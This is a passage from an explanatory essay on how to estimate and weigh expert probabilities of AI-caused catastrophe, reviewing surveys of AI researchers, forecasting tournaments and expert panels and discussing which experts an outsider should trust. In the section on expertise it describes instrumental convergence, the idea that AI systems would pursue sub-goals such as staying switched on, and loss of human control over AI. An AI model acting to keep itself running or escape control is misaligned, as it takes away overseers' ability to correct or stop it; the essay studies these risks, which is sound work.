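The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. With the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, the expected number of deaths rises from about 6.5 to about 6,500. Almost all of this risk comes from the chance of a flaw, so lowering the report's own figure would hardly change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Using that figure instead of one in a billion would still give a total of about one in a million.

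The share of scientific arguments that are wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues separate three sources of error. The calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The model can leave something out, as happened with the lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb. The theory behind the model can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundred times too young, partly because nobody then knew of radioactivity.

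The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which opened in New York in 2000, also contained a flaw. Before it opened, physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying stars, and they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored the observation selection effect, which is that people can only find themselves in a place that has not been destroyed. Correcting for this lowered the limit on the risk to one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, although experts had missed it.

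The weakest number in the example is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and his colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. A flaw in a proof of safety doesn't create a danger, and a physicist might reasonably put the chance of disaster at one in a million even if the proof is flawed. The total would then be about two in a billion, barely above the report's own figure. The rule shows that a tiny calculated risk is not enough to establish safety, but the answer of one in a million depends on two guesses and is no more reliable than they are.

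Independent arguments can reduce the chance that a flaw makes the conclusion wrong. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments that black holes made by the LHC would not be dangerous. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have been trapped inside the Earth. If both of those arguments failed, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for there to be a danger, though they share some physics and so are not completely independent.

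### Applying the rule to AI

The rule gives a weighted average of two probabilities, so it pulls an extreme estimate back towards the middle from either end. Take the 99.99% that Roman Yampolskiy gives for doom. Suppose that an argument for this number is 80% likely to be sound, and that the chance of doom is 10% if it isn't. The total is

0.9999 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.82

or 82%. If the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, the total drops to 55%. To stay at 99.99% with the same 10% fallback, a person would need an argument that makes doom completely certain and has less than one chance in 9,000 of being wrong. No argument about a technology that doesn't yet exist comes close to that standard.

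Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million also needs to allow for the chance that their reasoning is mistaken. If that chance is 1%, and the risk of catastrophe would be 5% if they were mistaken, their total estimate should be about 0.05%, which is 500 times their original figure.

For estimates in the middle, such as Carlsmith's 5%, allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong can raise or lower the total, depending on how high the risk would be in that case. Suppose his argument has an even chance of being sound. If the risk would otherwise be 1%, the total falls to 3%, and if it would otherwise be 20%, the total rises to 12.5%. It is also easy to count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith says he had already tried to adjust his six figures for the fact that visions of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he talks to are worried about AI. A reader who lowers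 his 5% for those reasons is repeating an adjustment that Carlsmith has already made, at least roughly.

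## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Carlsmith's 5% was one person's estimate, developed in a long report. Other researchers have asked dozens or thousands of people a short question and reported the median answer. The median estimates of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI researchers, safety leaders and superforecasters range from 0.38% to 25%, but they don't all concern the same event or period.

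### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In autumn 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published in one of six prominent AI venues (five conferences and a journal), and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,321 of them, picked at random, estimated the chance of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline given. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

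The mean is three times the median because some researchers gave very high numbers. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce the same median and mean, and the 55% answer would account for two-thirds of the mean. The 5% is the answer of the researcher in the middle, not a figure that most researchers agree on.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the median on the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose slightly to 18.3%.

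The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median tends to stay at 5% for a while and then jump to 10%. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had written 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%. The small rise in the mean is probably a better guide to how far opinion moved. 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

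Higher estimates did not produce agreement on what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. The share who wanted *much* slower progress had grown from 5% to 9% in a year. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have hardened during 2025 and 2026, but the questions also differed, since the newer one was about slowing the most advanced projects and the earlier one was about the best overall pace.

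### Whether the people who replied are typical

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, and about 10% did in 2024. A majority of those who replied in 2023 put the risk at 5% or more. In the worst case, if everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was below 5%, fewer than one in ten of the researchers invited would have put it at 5% or more.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this did not happen. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and the group paid participants so that it would hear from more than just enthusiasts. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so very few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". The response rate of 15% is fairly normal, since an analysis of 199 surveys suggests that about 10% of people reply when an organisation writes to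 20,000 or more.

The best evidence that the result doesn't just come from a few worried researchers is the response of participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have signed up because they were afraid of AI, and their median was also 5%. But they had discussed the subject a few times at most, so their 5% can't be based on much.

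The sample may lean the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. It isn't clear whether including more of them would have raised or lowered the risk estimate.

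AI Impacts also admits that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction rather than disempowerment. Some of the participants who could add comments described outcomes other than extinction, and the group suspects that literal extinction accounts for a fairly small part of the figure. Headlines that give AI researchers' estimate of the chance of human extinction as 5% therefore probably overstate it.

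Extinction is not most researchers' main worry. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. When more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked in another survey to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about false information, because it is already a problem.

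### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI Impacts participants answered dozens of questions in one sitting, without discussion. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 169 people several months to make their forecasts. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

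The participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, so that each side could develop its own case. Next, the organisers mixed the teams. In the last stage, participants read the arguments of another mixed team and could revise their forecasts again.

By the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Few participants had changed their minds after months of argument. Individual estimates differed much more than the two medians did. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, one participant in twenty put the risk at about one in a million or less, and one in twenty put it at 37% or more.

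In the tournament, humanity counted as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Eight billion people living comfortably under AI rulers they could not remove would therefore not count, though they would in the AI Impacts survey. The tournament also had a deadline, which the main AI Impacts question did not. The AI experts' 3% and the AI researchers' 5% could therefore reflect the same beliefs.

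### How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament had 172 questions, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of them were known. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests, and the forecasters had underestimated it in all four. The percentages below are the chances they gave in 2022 to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
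| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI but better on green technology. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less technological change than experts did on all six questions, which made them less accurate on AI, where change was fast, and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow.

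The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than well-educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that predicted no change. The formula did well because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts.

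The participants whose short-range forecasts were in the most accurate quarter and those in the least accurate quarter held no consistently different views about the risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Since it doesn't help an outsider choose between 3% and 0.38%, that choice has to depend on other reasons for trusting one group more than the other.

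But 38 questions covering about three years are a weak test, and only a few were about AI. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, whom it questions repeatedly about AI. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

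| Chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the rapid scenario as roughly five times as dangerous, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the ratio is more than twelve to one. Forecasters on both sides of the argument wrote that rapid progress was dangerous because it left governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever get so large, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

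These estimates are conditional, so an overall figure depends on how likely rapid progress is. The institute had earlier reported that experts on the same panel saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030, which seemed to supply that probability. Using that number, and treating every other outcome as slow progress, would give a risk by 2100 of 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 3.8%.

The experts estimated how many members of their own panel would say, in 2030, that the "rapid" scenario was the closest match to reality. The average estimate was 23% of panellists, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics including titotal pointed out the difference, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now has wording that reflects it.

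The two quantities can differ widely. An expert who is certain that progress will fall short of the rapid scenario, but expects 23% of her colleagues to say it was reached, would answer 23%. Another expert could give the same answer while being certain that the rapid scenario will come true, if he expects most colleagues to deny it. The institute asks about colleagues because their votes can be counted, while nobody can directly measure which scenario has come true. As a result, the 23% can't serve as a weight in the calculation above.

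The panel's forecasts also depend heavily on how severe an event has to be to count. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's estimate was 35%. Superforecasters were thus slightly more confident than experts that AI would cause harm on this scale, although in 2022 they had been much less worried than AI experts about extinction.

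### Two groups with higher estimates

The 21.5% in Scribner's chart comes from a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks from AI, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. The highest, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons.

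The study's three thresholds for "catastrophic" (a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or harm on the scale of a civilisation) are not equally hard to reach. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, so fraud could cause $100 billion of losses in a very bad year, which would be far less serious than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may have had only one kind of harm in mind, and that financial loss may be the easiest to picture.

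The Delphi experts' answers still look high next to those of the standing panel. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that the smaller event, which need kill only 50 people, would happen by 2050, and a 25% chance that, if it happened at all, it would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 15% chance by 2031, whereas the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a much worse outcome from a single type of risk. The gap is partly because the Delphi figures are means, which a few high answers can pull up, and partly because only the Delphi study counts intangible harms such as the loss of democracy. The two groups may also disagree.

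Adding up the Delphi estimates would be a mistake, because the 24 risks overlap. An AI that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The experts thought realistic safety measures would help, but they still put five of the risks above 10% with those measures in place.

People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe also give high estimates. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey and agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. They have probably thought about the question more than almost anyone, but most of them would not be in the field if they considered the risk tiny, so the 25% is best read as a description of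 what that community believes.

### The estimates side by side

| Study | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
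| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, May–June 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
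| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

(The table leaves out the 241 language models that answered the AI Impacts question for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), since they were probably repeating published polls.)

Several apparent disagreements in the table may not be real, because the questions differ. A person could consistently give 3% to extinction by 2100, 5% to extinction or disempowerment at any time, and 10% to the death of a tenth of humanity after rapid progress. Two of the gaps are harder to explain this way. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question, with the same deadline, after hearing each other's arguments, and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight. The safety leaders' 25% is also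 far above the 5% that Grace and colleagues found when they asked 655 researchers about much the same outcome within 100 years. That deadline falls after 2100, so if anything it should have raised the researchers' figure.

### What respondents expect to go well

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Nearly two-thirds of all participants thought both extremes possible. A high p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to whether someone also expects AI to do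 a great deal of good.

Other surveys have found similar optimism among specialists. According to Portfolio, 56% of AI experts told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel thought that by 2040 AI would rank as a "technology of the century". None of these answers gives the size of the expected benefit in cures or years of life, which an expected value calculation would need. The panel's organisers planned to make AI's benefits the subject of their next survey.

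### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts gave different participants slightly different questions to see whether the wording mattered. In 2023, participants who estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A separate group of 661 estimated the chance that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

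The second question is narrower. Losing control of an AI that then kills everyone is one way AI advances could cause extinction, but there are others, such as someone using an AI to design a virus. The second answer should therefore be no higher than the first. With groups this large, chance would rarely produce such a difference in the means, and the smaller 2022 survey had the same two medians. The researchers seem to have made the same mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland, probably because mentioning loss of control gives a reason for the disaster.

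The format of the question also matters. When participants had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, they gave the extremely bad ones 9% on average, little more than half of 16.2%, although they had been told to assume that AI better than humans at everything would exist. The average was probably lower because they also had to assign some of the total to good outcomes.

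Forecasts of when AI will overtake people are even less stable. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For every occupation, the equivalent date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. By the end of 2024 they had moved to 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. The answers also depended on whether people named the year in which the chance would reach 50% or gave the chance for particular years. People put machines that can do every task 17 years away when asked the first way and 34 years away when asked the second. Anyone who estimates the risk of extinction by a particular date also has to judge timing, so those estimates have the same problem.

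The largest wording effect appeared in an experiment that the tournament's organisers ran with college graduates. One group estimated the chance of extinction in the usual way. Another group first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million, enough to turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

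Both versions of the question influence the answer. People asked for a percentage tend to think in whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Those who have just read about lightning may assume that extinction is similarly unlikely. The experiment suggests that many respondents had no particular number in mind before they were asked, and chose one based on the scale they were given.

AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers are affected in the same way. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody has replicated the effect. It also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give slightly higher estimates than the rest, although they must have come across plenty of small probabilities. But people who already fear AI are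 more likely to spend time thinking about it, which weakens this last argument. AI Impacts could test for the effect by giving the lightning version to a random half of its next sample.

Differences in wording and audience can also combine to change survey results. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the AI Impacts question for people attending a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer before the talk was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the median of 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. After the talk, it was in the 60% to 80% range.

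Most of the gap before the talk probably comes from who chose to attend. But Kestin and Soares had also told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so their answers were conditional estimates, like Marcus Williams's 70%. People picked one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. The lowest was "under 5%" and the middle was 40–60%, described as roughly a coin flip. Unsure people often pick the middle option, and the scale couldn't distinguish people who thought the risk was 4% from those who thought it was one in a billion.

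## Which experts an outsider should believe

At the end of the 2022 tournament, after months of argument, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was still eight times the superforecasters'. A newcomer is unlikely to resolve by their own reasoning a disagreement that those people could not. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and past record.

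### Arguments

Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only a specialist can check, from exoteric ones, which anyone can. Whether a safety technique that works on small models will work on larger ones is an esoteric question. Anyone can check that Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, or notice a route to catastrophe that his premises don't cover. The debate about AI risk includes many exoteric statements, which makes it easier to follow than most scientific disputes. But a reader can understand every sentence of an argument and still not know how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, or which objections the writer has left out.

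A layperson can also look at how experts respond to each other's arguments. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more, even if the layperson can't judge the rebuttals. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Written exchanges are therefore a better guide than debates on stage.

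Neither side has clearly won on this test. Gowers has dropped his old objection about machines needing wants, and the attack on Hugging Face is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. But Chan and colleagues concede that practical obstacles could slow even a superhuman AI. Many of the best-known estimates, including the one in Hubinger's post, come with no argument to assess.

### Agreement

Goldman shows that having more experts on one side can, by itself, be worthless as evidence. If a guru has a thousand disciples who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, and a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

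Suppose an expert, X, asserts a claim, *H*, and the listener adjusts their odds on *H* to take account of this. If a second expert, Y, then agrees, the listener should multiply the new odds by

P(Y agrees | X asserts *H*, and *H* is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X asserts *H*, and *H* is false)

If Y always copies X, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. They also don't change if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistake, perhaps by running a separate experiment or looking hard for flaws in X's reasoning.

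For example, two experts might each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. A listener who starts out 50% confident in an answer should move to 80% after the first expert gives it, and to 94% if the second independently agrees. If the second just copied the first, the listener should stay at 80%.

Most real cases lie between these two. Statisticians describe how far two people's errors go together with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair in a group of *n* equally accurate people has the same correlation, their average is as accurate as the average of

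*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' main question in 2023 would be worth about ten independent ones, and surveying a million more would not raise that above ten. Nobody knows the real correlation, since measuring it would require knowing the right answers. But AI researchers attend the same conferences and read many of the same papers, so it is unlikely to be zero.

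Language models are an extreme case of agreement between sources that aren't independent. Julian Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo published polls and the choices developers made in training.

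The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. This rise doesn't fit the idea that the models simply repeat published estimates. Kauk says better models may have more information about what AI can do, but that his data don't show this. He suggests testing whether models still produce similar estimates when developers leave published ones out of the training text. Until someone does that, the 241 answers add almost nothing to the surveys that may already be in the models' training data.

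When experts are split, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more accurate and more independent. Goldman would not advise a layperson to believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists. Agreement is most useful when it is nearly complete, and AI researchers are far from agreeing on the size of the risk.

### Credentials and the relevant expertise

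A degree or a prize shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's work, so it is another form of agreement and has the same weakness if a whole field is mistaken. It also covers only the subject in which the person earned it, and the extinction claim draws on several. Carlsmith's argument depends on whether people can build the dangerous systems and how hard safe ones are to build, which are mostly questions for engineers. It also depends on whether companies will want to build the dangerous ones, which is partly a question for economists, and on whether governments could regain control after a trillion dollars of damage, which is a question for people who study armies, infrastructure and disasters. Hinton's Nobel Prize is good evidence that he understands neural networks, but little evidence that he can predict how governments would respond to an attack. The same is true of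 LeCun's credentials, which are just as impressive, though he reaches the opposite conclusion.

The philosopher Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. That claim is too sweeping, since weather forecasters are good at predicting rain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions where events follow stable patterns and mistakes soon come to light. Engineers who train AI systems get that kind of feedback about whether a model works, but not about whether AI could cause human extinction.

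The people who have studied the extinction argument most closely are AI safety researchers, and many other AI researchers don't know their work well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students, about two-thirds of them academics. One question was about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

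The experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, an outsider should give more weight to the worried experts, because they are better informed.

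But people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The field's terms also come from the safety community, so knowing them is partly a sign of belonging to it. Similarly, people who can define transubstantiation are more likely to be Catholic, but that is weak evidence that the doctrine is true.

The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It includes about ten safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship programme that also funded the work, and they alone could account for much of the pattern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. About 90% of the people Field invited did not take part.

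Field also ran an experiment in which he gave each participant one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that did not mention existential risk. If knowledge raises concern, the warnings should have had more effect than the news article, but opinions barely moved and the changes were not statistically significant. This is only slight evidence against the first explanation, because only 87 people got past the reading and a few minutes with an excerpt is very different from years of study.

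The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning, especially its harder concepts. An outsider might therefore look for people who know both AI safety and machine learning well and see whether they agree, though surveys rarely report that group's views separately.

### Interests and selection

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Funding can have such an effect without anyone lying.

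AI companies could gain from warnings about their own products. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, points out that rich companies could afford strict regulation, which might keep newcomers out. Talk of extinction also distracts people from harms that AI companies cause now, such as violations of privacy. It also works as advertising, because software powerful enough to kill everyone sounds capable of replacing employees. The investor Michael Burry called the companies' push for a slowdown "self-serving", since Chinese and open-source developers are catching up with them, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. The American vice president, JD Vance, similarly said that the companies' requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says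 JD Vance*.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers all these stories clearly false. Most of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation, and over half of all respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast interview, while employed at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race and hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate. Experts who offer reassurance can have interests at stake too. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

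This is strong evidence that company leaders did not invent the danger to sell their products. It is weaker evidence about the remedies they propose, because a person can sincerely fear something and still prefer the solution that suits their business. An outsider can accept that Amodei's fear is sincere and still check whether a particular rule would mainly hurt his competitors. A rule that hurts them might still be needed, though. Few people would abolish licences for nuclear power stations just because they keep small firms out.

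Testimony is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Tobacco companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, but they had a financial interest in doing so. Jacob Coxon, who warned about AI, gave up his shares in Anthropic by leaving, as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop*. He had worked there for four months, and his shares would have become his after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, which someone trying to damage the company would have left out. He still has some financial interest, since he holds OpenAI stock, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, but the slowdown he wants would be at least as likely to lower its value as to raise it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left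 OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million.

LaBossiere says the insiders who warn of extinction could be lying, right, or sincerely mistaken. Sacrifices like these make lying much less likely, but they can't show whether the insiders are right, because people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

Even with no money at stake, many people in a profession can share a belief because it led them to join. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many people become AI researchers because they expect AI to change the world, and that someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can easily believe it might be disastrous. They think the effect is stronger in AI safety, where a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment.

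Suppose 10,000 people study the question with equal care. One thousand conclude that the risk is 20% and the other 9,000 that it is 1%, so the average estimate is 2.9%. If half of the worried group go to work in AI safety but only one in 50 of the others do, the field will have 500 worried members and 180 unworried ones. A survey of the field would find a median of 20% and an average of 15%. Even if everyone answered honestly, the survey would overstate the risk estimates that people reach after careful study.

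Selection can also lower estimates, because people who think AI is far too dangerous to build may refuse to work on it. Those who stay have a motive to believe that their work is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters, too, lean towards worry, because their community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as a priority. If so, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is more striking, because that bias would be expected to raise it.

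### Track record

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. His example is a solar eclipse predicted for a certain day in 2130. Today only an astronomer can tell whether the prediction is right, but on the day anyone in the right place can look up and see. Somebody who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, they can vouch for others, including the people they train.

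An outsider can judge experts by their track records when the question is AI's progress. The tournament's AI experts forecast that progress better than its superforecasters did, and Kokotajlo's predictions from 2021 held up well. Nobody can check a claim about extinction this way, and the tournament's good short-range forecasters did not share a particular view of the long-range risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that someone who exaggerates small risks can't be identified from a track record. They imagine two forecasters. F always gives the true probability of an event, and G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only one question in 100. They calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic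 scoring rule. F would need about a trillion under the Brier rule, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not).

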